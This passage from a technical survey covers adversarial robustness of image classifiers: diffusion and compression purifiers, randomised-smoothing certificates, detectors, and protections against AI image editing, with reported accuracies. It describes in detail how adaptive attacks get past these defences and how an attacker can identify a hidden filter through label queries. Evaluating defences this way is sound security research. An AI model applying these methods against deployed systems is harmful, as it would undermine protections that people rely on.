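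*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, illustrates the third difficulty with response maps, images of how each purifier alters a clean input. A mean filter, a Gaussian blur and JPEG largely preserve the structure of the picture. The diffusion purifiers make stronger, structured changes even though there is no attack to remove. The comparison is visual and uses a single clean input, but a short calculation supports the reasoning. If a purifier moves every picture by at most $r$, then

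$$\big\|[P(x+\delta)-P(x)]-\delta\big\| \le 2r.$$

When $r$ is much smaller than δ, the purifier passes δ on nearly unchanged, and the identity is a good stand-in for it. When $r$ is larger than δ, the bound is not useful. The image-quality figures in *DBLP* imply that DiffPure's output differs from the clean picture by a root-mean-square of about 16 brightness levels, while a 4/255 attack changes each pixel by at most 4.

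The same July study computed attacks on 500 ImageNet images at 4/255 using a diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tested them, unchanged, on other purifiers. With the identity approximation, the attack succeeded on 78% of images behind a mean filter, 54% behind JPEG and 16% behind DiffPure. With the three-step purifier's real gradients, its success rate against DiffPure rose to 64%. Ordinary PGD on the bare classifier succeeded on only 6% of images behind DiffPure, and DiffPure made the classifier mislabel about 5% of images without any attack. A static test would therefore have found almost nothing wrong with DiffPure, even though an attack that never queried it succeeded on most images. The attack also takes only 2.3 minutes per image.

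### DiffPure's falling robust accuracy

Estimates of DiffPure's robustness fell as the attacks improved. The figures below, which *NADD* collects, are for CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and the same type of classifier, a WideResNet-28-10:

| Purifier | Clean | BPDA with EOT | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure (2022) | 90.1% | 81.5% | 63.1% | 46.8% |
| Lee and Kim (2023) | 90.2% | 82.3% | 70.5% | 55.8% |
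| Higher-noise purifier (2026) | 90.2% | 85.2% | 71.1% | 59.5% |

(Lee and Kim's purifier ran once per image in the BPDA test and eight times in the others.)

Nie and colleagues, who introduced DiffPure, reported the 81.5% robust accuracy under BPDA. They also attacked through the purifier with the adjoint method, which computes approximate gradients without storing every step. Lee and Kim showed that using the adjoint method can overstate robust accuracy. To fit the gradient computation in memory, they used fewer, longer denoising steps when computing gradients, then tested the resulting adversarial examples on the full purifier. PGD with these gradients, averaged over random draws, reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.8%, about 35 points below the BPDA figure, with the same purifier and perturbation budget.

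AutoAttack was the weaker of the two gradient attacks on every row, possibly because it was designed for classifiers that always give the same answer for the same input. Evaluators often treat it as the stricter test, but quoting only the AutoAttack column overstates the robustness of each of these purifiers by at least 11 points.

These estimates may fall further. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) object that Lee and Kim tested their own improved purifier only with the attack that had broken DiffPure, not with one designed for the new system. Lee and Kim reported 42.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. In a small test at 8/255, Räber and colleagues reduced it to about 20%. The doubled budget accounts for some of that drop, but nobody has measured how much.

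Still, 46.8% is far above the 0% that adaptive attacks reached against the light purifiers in earlier tests, so an attacker probably needs a larger change to defeat a diffusion purifier. How much larger is unclear, because all of these results come from attacks that used a fixed budget and may not have converged.

### Turning up the noise

*NADD* (January 2026) proposes adding much more noise than DiffPure does. Its default is a standard deviation of 16, on a scale where CIFAR-10 pixel values run from −1 to 1. That much noise makes a picture unrecognisable, so the method adds a correction at each denoising step that pulls the result towards a target. The target is the input picture plus a random offset whose length lies between two set limits. These limits are supposed to keep the output close enough to the input to preserve its class but too far from it to reproduce the attack.

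The input here is the attacked picture, so the corrections feed the adversarial change back in. When they continued to the last step, robust accuracy fell almost to zero. The best results came from stopping them once the noise had fallen to about 0.4 to 0.6 and letting the diffusion model finish alone. Initial noise of 16 destroys nearly all the information in the picture, so most of what survives must come through the corrections. The noise remaining when they stop may therefore matter more for removing the attack than the initial noise. Raising the initial noise from 0.5 to 16 did improve robust accuracy, with little effect on clean accuracy, but raising it to 32 made robust accuracy worse.

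The tests are more careful than most. The method needs fewer than 40 steps, so the attack could use full gradients, with 20 draws at each of 200 PGD steps on CIFAR-10. The purifier's accuracy under this attack was 59.5%, the highest for any purifier in the table above. But the best adversarially trained network in the same comparison kept 63.4% accuracy under the attack that was most effective against it. The purifier has higher accuracy only when both are tested with AutoAttack.

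On ImageNet, *NADD* claims a record of 44.2% at 4/255, two points above Lee and Kim. The test used 512 images, so sampling error alone is about 4 points either way. The two results may also come from different attacks, because *NADD*'s table labels all its ImageNet figures as AutoAttack results, while Räber and colleagues and *DBLP* both list Lee and Kim's as a PGD result. The improvement in speed, from 47 seconds per image to 1.1, is much clearer.

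### Learned compression

A learned compressor is a generative purifier that needs less compute. One network, the encoder, turns the image into a compact code, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the image from that code. The pair can be trained for low distortion, so that the output closely matches the input, or for realism, so that the output looks like a natural photograph even where the decoder has to add texture missing from the code.

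Räber and colleagues attacked several of these on ImageNet. The most instructive case is Hyperprior, a compressor trained for low distortion. PGD through its true gradients at 4/255 had no effect, leaving 78.8% accuracy against 78.7% on clean images. Random numbers worked just as well in place of those gradients, so the gradients carried no useful information. A static attack that ignored the compressor lowered accuracy to 48.8%, and BPDA with the identity in the backward pass lowered it to 10.9%. When they trained a small network to imitate the compressor and used its gradients in the backward pass instead, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

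Realistic compressors were harder to break. A model called CRDR has a setting for realism, which allows a comparison within one design. These are its accuracies against PGD through the true gradients at 4/255, on 5,000 images:

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

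The classifier does better on realistic output even without an attack, which explains part of the advantage. It doesn't explain all of it, because after 400 steps the high setting keeps 31% of its clean accuracy and the low setting only 17%. Räber and colleagues suggest that invented texture covers the adversarial pattern, and that realistic output stays within the range of pictures the classifier was built for. But these decoders are deterministic, so the invented texture is a fixed function of the input and an attack can steer it.

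They also argue that realism isn't just hiding the gradients, because the classifier's loss is about equally rough around attacked images at both settings (standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.32, against 0.05 without a compressor). This suggests that realism adds no extra gradient masking, but it also means that there is some masking at both settings. Their main comparison also used only 10 steps, which the table shows to be far too few. When they put CRDR in front of eleven leading adversarially trained classifiers, accuracy fell on every one.

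Attacks that use the identity approximation are weak here too. At 4/255, such an attack cut accuracy with JPEG from 70.3% to 18.7%, but accuracy with the high-realism CRDR only from 61.7% to 56.4%. An evaluator who used only this attack would have concluded that CRDR was nearly immune.

### A vote with a proven radius

All these figures are upper bounds that a later attack may lower. Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound. Like region classification, it takes a vote over many noisy copies of a picture, but its noise is Gaussian and its result comes with a proof. Classifiers usually do badly on noisy pictures, so Salman and colleagues put a trained denoiser in front of the classifier in 2020, and in 2022 Carlini and colleagues used one step of a diffusion model as the denoiser.

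Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and suppose $p$ is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the vote keeps this label for every change δ with

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of Φ. The proof needs no assumption about the network. Among all classifiers that give the label to a share $p$ of the copies, the one that loses it soonest has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier the share $p$ equals $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, with $m$ the distance to the boundary, so the picture can move by $m = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ before the share drops to one half. Any other shape of boundary can only do as well or better.

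Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the evaluator estimates it from fresh noisy copies. Suppose σ is 0.25 and 930 of 1,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 picture get the label "cat". With 99.9% confidence, $p$ is then at least 0.90. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.90) \approx 1.28$,

$$R \ge 0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32.$$

No change shorter than 0.32 can alter the vote, regardless of what the attacker knows. That covers the typical minimum-norm change of 0.21 but falls far short of the 1.74 that an 8/255 attack can use. Spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values, a change of 0.32 shifts each one by about 1.5 brightness levels. Even if all 1,000 copies agreed, the proven radius would be about 0.62, so larger radii need more noise, which reduces accuracy. The certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, so if the vote is wrong on the clean picture, it stays wrong under any change within the proven radius.

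A single purified prediction has no such guarantee, even from the same denoiser at the same noise level. One run returns one random draw, and doesn't reveal $p$. With $p = 0.90$, one run in ten gives a different label before anyone attacks. For a change of length 0.2, the theory promises only that a single run keeps the label with probability

$$\Phi(1.28 - 0.2/0.25) \approx 0.68.$$

Taking a vote over many DiffPure outputs would restore the guarantee, because DiffPure's denoiser receives the input only after noise has been added. At 4.1 seconds per run, 1,000 copies would take more than an hour for one picture, so one-step denoisers are better suited to voting. A vote wouldn't restore the guarantee in the same way for the two newer designs, because the corrections in *NADD* and the edge maps in *DBLP* carry information from the attacked picture that bypasses the noise, and the proof covers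 only information that passes through the noise.

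## Deciding where cheap purification still helps

The adaptive attacks that defeated light purifiers mostly assumed an attacker who knows the purifier, can run it as often as needed and can discard failed attempts. Many real attackers lack at least one of these advantages, so a filter that fails the adaptive tests may still stop them. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) argues that JPEG compression is practical because most operating systems can already encode and decode JPEG files, and compressing a picture requires no knowledge of the model or the attack.

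A defender who relies on a single purification step has to say what the attacker can't do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) list what such rules should specify: the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system and range of possible changes, and whether the attacker or defender moves first. They argue that papers on defences against small changes have mostly studied rules that match no specific security concern, and that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should give at least one realistic example of where it applies.

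In one of their own examples, someone illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automated copyright check. Viewers will tolerate cropping or a re-filmed television screen, so the streamer has no reason to keep the change small. A filter that triples the size of the smallest successful change wouldn't hinder the streamer. Such a filter can only help where something forces the attacker to stay close to the original picture.

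### When the attacker does not know the preprocessing

*FAdeML* (2018) sorts attackers by their access to the filter. An attacker who can alter the image after filtering bypasses the purifier. Other attackers have to alter the data either before the camera or sensor captures it or between capture and filtering. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that filters greatly weaken every attack it tested when the attacker can't reach the filtered image. It adds that a change made before capture must be large enough for the camera to record, which rules out many minimum-norm changes even without a filter.

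The defender should value a filter as a secret if it works only while the attacker doesn't know about it. The 2×2 median filter on CIFAR-10 had a distortion ratio of about 1, so an attacker who learns of it needs almost no extra distortion to succeed. The static recovery rate therefore estimates how well the filter works while it is secret, and the adaptive result measures how much protection remains once the attacker knows about it.

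Attackers may also be able to guess which purifier the defender uses, since only a few light ones are in common use. A fair test is an attack that averages its gradients over a list of plausible filters and settings, without knowing which one the defender chose. If the recovery rate stays high against that attack, secrecy gives some protection. The claim that secrecy helps fails if the attack succeeds, or if the defender uses software whose preprocessing anyone can look up.

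An attacker may lose little even when they truly don't know the preprocessing. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 using I-FGSM (also called BIM) with a budget of 8/255, then tested them on other networks. Restoring each network's usual resizing and cropping raised average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%. Most of the examples had already failed because they were made on a different network, and the preprocessing removed only about an eighth of the remaining errors.

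### When the attacker has few queries

An attacker who can query the deployed system doesn't need to know anything about the purifier. Label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump search using the labels the system returns, which already include the purifier's effect. Unknown preprocessing only makes the search less efficient.

Resizing shows how large the penalty can be. Suppose a system accepts pictures 1,024 pixels square and shrinks them to 224. The submitted picture has about 21 times as many pixels as the classifier's input, and most of a random change to it is fine detail that the resizing averages away. HopSkipJump estimates a direction from the labels of $B$ random changes in $N$ dimensions. When $B$ is much smaller than $N$, the cosine of the angle between its estimate and the true direction is about

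$$\sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi N}}.$$

With 21 times as many dimensions, the attacker needs 21 times as many queries for an equally good estimate. An attacker who knows about the resizing can avoid most of the extra queries by drawing the random changes at 224 pixels and enlarging them.

An attacker can also use the labels to work out which purifier the system uses. Rounding an image that is already rounded does nothing, and compressing a JPEG again at the same quality does very little. The attacker can collect images at the system's decision boundary, apply a guessed filter to each, and submit them again. The labels hardly ever change if the guess is right, but a wrong filter moves the images enough to flip some of them. If each label has a 50% chance of staying the same under a wrong guess, all ten labels in a set of ten images will stay the same only about once in a thousand tries. Testing 50 guesses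 on ten images each takes 500 queries. This test doesn't identify a purifier that adds random noise, because adding noise twice is different from adding it once.

A limit on queries can protect a system for longer than a secret filter, provided the defender can enforce it. To test this, someone who knows the purifier should run a strong label-only attack on the whole system and plot its success rate against the number of queries. The defender then has to compare that curve with the number of queries a real attacker could make, including from several accounts. The limit does not protect the system if the attacker can search on a substitute network and submit only the result. Fixed-budget examples often transfer between similar networks, so the evaluation should include them even when the query limit is strict.

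### When the attacker cannot change the image after release

Sometimes the attacker has to release an image before the defender chooses a defense. The attacker can't alter a poster once it is printed, or a picture once thousands of people have downloaded it. Gilmer and colleagues argue that this gives the defender a significant advantage. If the attacker's procedure doesn't depend on the defender's model, it produces images from a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect samples and train a new model on them. Similarly, a defender can try several filters on the released images and keep the one that works best.

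A static recovery rate is then the right measure, because the purifier only has to work on images that already exist. The defender should choose the filter on one part of the collection and measure recovery on another, since the best of 20 filters on a small sample will look better than it is. The attacker may also have prepared for filtering, as Lin and colleagues did with their product photos. The recovery rate on plain DeepFool examples would be a poor guide to the rate on such pictures.

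The advantage ends once an attacker can see which pictures failed and release new ones, because the attacker is then no longer drawing from a fixed distribution. Gilmer and colleagues say this has already happened in research on detectors. Several detectors worked against existing attacks until Carlini and Wagner wrote attacks that took them into account. Clearer rules in each paper might have avoided the repeated reversals.

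### Flagging an image instead of repairing it

A defender who can refuse an input doesn't need the correct label back. It is enough to notice that the label is fragile. Xu and colleagues recommend using their filters this way, and warn that relying on the filtered label alone may give attackers new openings. Their detector compares the classifier's softmax probabilities, $p$, before and after filtering:

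$$s(x) = \|p(x) - p(P(x))\|_1.$$

The score adds up the absolute changes in all the class probabilities and ranges from 0 to 2. If filtering changes a picture's probabilities from 98% "dog" and 2% "cat" to 10% and 90%, the score is 1.76. A clean picture that goes from 97% and 3% to 95% and 5% scores 0.04.

Xu and colleagues tested the detector with a 2×2 median filter on 12,000 images from each dataset, half of them clean and half of them static Carlini-Wagner examples. They chose the threshold on one half of the images and measured accuracy on the other:

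| Dataset | Threshold | Accuracy | Adversarial images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.11 | 98.80% | 99.3% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 87.50% | 95.3% | 20.3% |

They blame the weaker CIFAR-10 result on their inaccurate network, which gave unstable predictions for many clean images.

These accuracies assume that half of all inputs are attacks. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, then among 100,000 inputs the CIFAR-10 detector flags about 95 attacks and more than 20,000 clean images, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Even on MNIST, only about one alarm in 18 is real. That many false alarms may be tolerable if each one only requires the user to take another photo, but they are harder to accept if each one stops a vehicle.

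The note doesn't consider an attacker who adapts to the detector, though Xu and colleagues expected such an attack to be "non-trivial". *Adversarial Example Defenses* tried one on the combined version of the detector, which compares the classifier's outputs on the original image, a rounded copy and a median-filtered copy, and uses the largest difference between any two as its score. The attack has to make the classifier give nearly the same wrong answer for all three. The researchers ran the network on the original and median-filtered images and followed the gradients from both. They left rounding out of the optimisation but included it when they computed the score, and kept only images that scored below 0.3076.

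The attack succeeded on every image. On MNIST the average $L_2$ distortion was 4.76, which is 3.4 times the distortion needed without any defence but only 23% more than for rounding alone. The average score was 0.209. On CIFAR-10 the adversarial images had an average score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 average for the clean images they came from. No threshold on this score could catch most of those attacks without also flagging most clean images.

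*Shield* (2018), which proposes JPEG-based preprocessing, says that the method is not a complete defence and recommends combining it with other techniques. For detectors, the gain from layering was small. *Adversarial Example Defenses* combined three separately designed detectors on CIFAR-10, and the distortion needed to fool the classifier and evade all three rose from 0.11 to 0.18. The paper suggests that the detectors share weaknesses, because examples made to evade one of them often evaded another, in one pairing 96% of the time. A defender who adds a layer should therefore attack all the layers together and report how much the required distortion rises.

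### Using noise to detect an attack

Roth and colleagues detect attacks by adding noise and watching how the logits shift. If $y$ is the predicted class and $i$ any other class, the detector estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[f_i(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)\big] - \big[f_i(x) - f_y(x)\big],$$

which is how much ground class $i$ gains on the prediction when noise $\eta$ is added. It flags the image if any class gains more than a threshold. The class that gains unusually much is also a guess at the true label, so the method can repair as well as detect.

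Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two ways an unusually large gain can arise. Suppose that on a typical clean image, noise cuts the predicted class's lead from 8 to 7.5, a gain of 0.5 for the runner-up. On a minimum-norm example, the predicted class might lead by 0.1 before the noise and trail by 2 after it, a gain of 2.1. On a PGD example, noise might cut the lead from 30 to 20, a gain of 10. The detector flags the minimum-norm example because it is so close to the boundary and the PGD example because its confidence is abnormal.

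An attacker should therefore aim for ordinary confidence. Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and minimised

$$\|f(x') - f(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

so that the adversarial image got the same logits as a normal member of the wrong class. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, where Roth and colleagues had claimed 71.4% detection, this always fooled the classifier and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks. A version that combined ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When they also averaged the same objective over random noise, detection fell to 0%, below the detector's false-alarm rate.

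Roth and colleagues had already tested PGD with averaging over noise, and the attack mostly failed. Averaging made the examples resistant to noise, but PGD's loss still drove the classifier's confidence on them far above normal. *Are Odds Really Odd?* by Hosseini and colleagues (2019) presents a very similar attack. The two groups developed their attacks independently, which suggests that a determined attacker would find one too.

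### A test for being too near or too far

A detector can also check directly that an image isn't too far from the boundary. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that random noise rarely changes a natural image's label, yet a gradient attack can change it in a few steps. Noise easily disturbs a minimum-norm adversarial example, while an example pushed deeper into its class to resist noise, as OPTMARGIN does, should take more gradient steps to move out. The detector measures how much the softmax output changes under Gaussian noise, then runs an attack on the submitted image and counts the steps needed to reach a chosen class and to reach any other class. It rejects the image if any of these numbers is too high.

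This test works only if the boundary bends around the adversarial example, so that the example must lie farther past the boundary to resist noise. If the boundary were flat, resistance to noise and the number of gradient steps would both depend only on the distance to it, and an example with an overshoot of 100% would look just like a clean image. In the curvature model from earlier, an adversarial example that resists noise as well as a clean image at distance $d$ has to lie $d + \sigma^2 N/R$ past the boundary. On CIFAR-10 with $R = 30$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the extra depth is only 0.01, which would be hard to detect by counting gradient steps. With $\sigma = 0.1$ it is about 1, several times the usual distance to the boundary. The real figure is probably smaller, because the boundary seems to flatten farther out, but strong noise should still help the detector.

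Yu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their ImageNet network tolerated noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ and their CIFAR-10 network only 0.01, and the detector did worse on CIFAR-10. They advise against using the detector where the classifier can't tolerate much noise on clean images. On ImageNet, the detector caught at least 97.6% of attacks at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03, with 5% false alarms, when the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector.

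They also wrote an adaptive attack whose loss had four terms: one to change the label, one to resist noise, and two to keep other classes within a single gradient step. These are the ImageNet detection rates for the PGD version at a budget of 0.1, with 20% false alarms:

| Attack's learning rate | Noise check alone | Steps to a chosen class alone | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
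| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

As the attack got better at passing the noise check, it did worse on the step count. Yu and colleagues concluded that an attacker can't easily satisfy both criteria. The full test can still catch fewer attacks than one check alone, because each check needs a looser threshold to keep total false alarms at 20%. In the worst case, the test detected 49% of attacks, compared with nearly 0% for feature squeezing, but it took about five seconds per clean image.

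Tramèr and colleagues found that the attacker didn't need the four-term loss. They ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD to get a confident adversarial image $x'$, then searched the straight line between it and the clean image $x$:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x.$$

They moved a point on the line closer to the boundary if it resisted noise but took too many steps to leave its class, and farther in if noise disturbed it. This is almost the same bisection used to measure overshoot, except that it searches for a depth where both checks pass. If a point failed both checks, they started again from a new $x'$. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the examples.

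The detector failed partly because its PGD implementation mistakenly used the raw gradient instead of its sign. The cross-entropy gradient is tiny when the classifier is confident, so the number of steps was a poor measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have done better with the sign, but leave open whether it would then be robust. Their result rules out the published detector but doesn't prove that every test of this kind must fail. Anyone who proposes another should first run the line search against it, because the search is so simple.

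### When the purifier acts last

Adversarial changes can also protect a picture. Before publishing it, an artist or photographer can add a small perturbation computed to make AI image editors produce poor results. The artist or photographer is then the defender, and anyone who purifies the picture to edit it without permission is the attacker. The defender fixes the perturbation at publication, before the attacker purifies the picture.

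In *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (March 2026), Zhao, Zhai and colleagues tested six such protections on 2,100 editing tasks. They computed every perturbation against one editor, the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a budget of 16/255. Their strongest purifier, EditorClean, adds noise to the picture and uses a different image model, FLUX.1-fill-dev, to redraw the scene without the noise. They fine-tuned it on about 2,000 public pictures with artificial noise, so it needed no examples of protected images. EditorClean takes about a minute per picture on a consumer graphics card.

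They compared each edit with the same edit of the clean picture, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). A higher PSNR means a closer match, and an increase of 3 decibels halves the mean squared difference. The last row shows how much the purifiers change edits of pictures that were never protected.

| Protection | No purifier | JPEG | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.70 | 16.27 | 18.53 |
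| AdvPaint | 13.83 | 16.94 | 19.35 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.24 | 18.35 | 19.32 |
| MIST | 14.57 | 16.32 | 17.87 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.66 | 16.39 | 17.52 |
| SDS | 16.03 | 16.98 | 19.14 |
| None | – | 22.23 | 19.58 |

EditorClean comes within about 2 decibels of its own result on unprotected pictures in every row. For AdvPaint and DiffusionGuard it comes within 0.3 decibels, so most of the remaining difference comes from the redrawing, not the protection. JPEG also improves every edit, but it stays well below the 22.23 decibels it reaches on unprotected pictures, so much of the protection survives compression.

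JPEG worked better against smaller perturbations, as it did against small FGSM budgets. It beat EditorClean at a budget of 8/255, where edits of DiffusionGuard pictures scored 20.31 after JPEG and 19.43 after EditorClean. At the same budget, Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model could learn an artist's style from protected pictures. A separate classifier recognised the style in 0.7% of the generated images when the model learned from MIST-protected work, 90.3% when that work had gone through JPEG first, and 99.7% when the artist had used no protection.

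JPEG compression was less reliable with another editor. When Zhao and colleagues computed PhotoGuard perturbations against Step1X-Edit, compression lowered PSNR from 20.13 to 16.85, although another image-quality measure improved. Switching editors may also defeat a protection without any purifier. Five other editors, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, edited pictures protected against Stable Diffusion about as well as clean ones, but the evidence is a few example pictures, with no measurements.

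Someone who wants to edit the picture only needs to defeat the existing perturbation, so a high static result is enough to show that the purifier works. The owner needs a much stronger guarantee, because the protection has to survive every purifier and editor that anyone may use later, including ones that don't exist yet, and the owner can't update copies already in circulation. Zhao and colleagues used each protection's default settings, so an owner who optimises the perturbation to survive JPEG might do better against JPEG, but would still face the other purifiers. Zhao and colleagues recommend testing protections on unfamiliar editors and realistic preprocessing, and combining them with records of where a picture came from and enforcement by platforms.

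### A short reporting form

A reader can use six entries to judge which of these situations a result applies to. The example gives those entries for the 2×2 median filter on CIFAR-10, using Xu and colleagues' static test and the adaptive attack from *Adversarial Example Defenses*.

| Entry | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Access to the classifier and purifier, number of queries, chance to try again | Knows the network but not the filter |
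| Attack objective | Minimum-norm or fixed-budget, targeted or untargeted, κ or its equivalent | Smallest $L_2$ change that gives a chosen wrong class with high confidence |
| Distortion | Norm and size after saving as 8-bit, with measured overshoot | Mean $L_2$ of 0.29; overshoot not measured |
| Recovery rate | Correct labels restored out of successful attacks, with third labels counted separately | 87 of 100 |
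| Clean accuracy | With and without the purifier | 89.3% with, 94.8% without |
| Adaptive result | Best attack through the purifier, and the distortion ratio | Success on every image; ratio 0.96 |

The adaptive attack was untargeted and used a different sample of images, so a new evaluation should run both attacks on the same images with the same goal. For a detector, the evaluation should replace the recovery rate with the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate. For a protected picture, the knowledge entry should list the editors and purifiers the owner planned for, and the adaptive entry should report the result for the best purifier the owner did not plan for.
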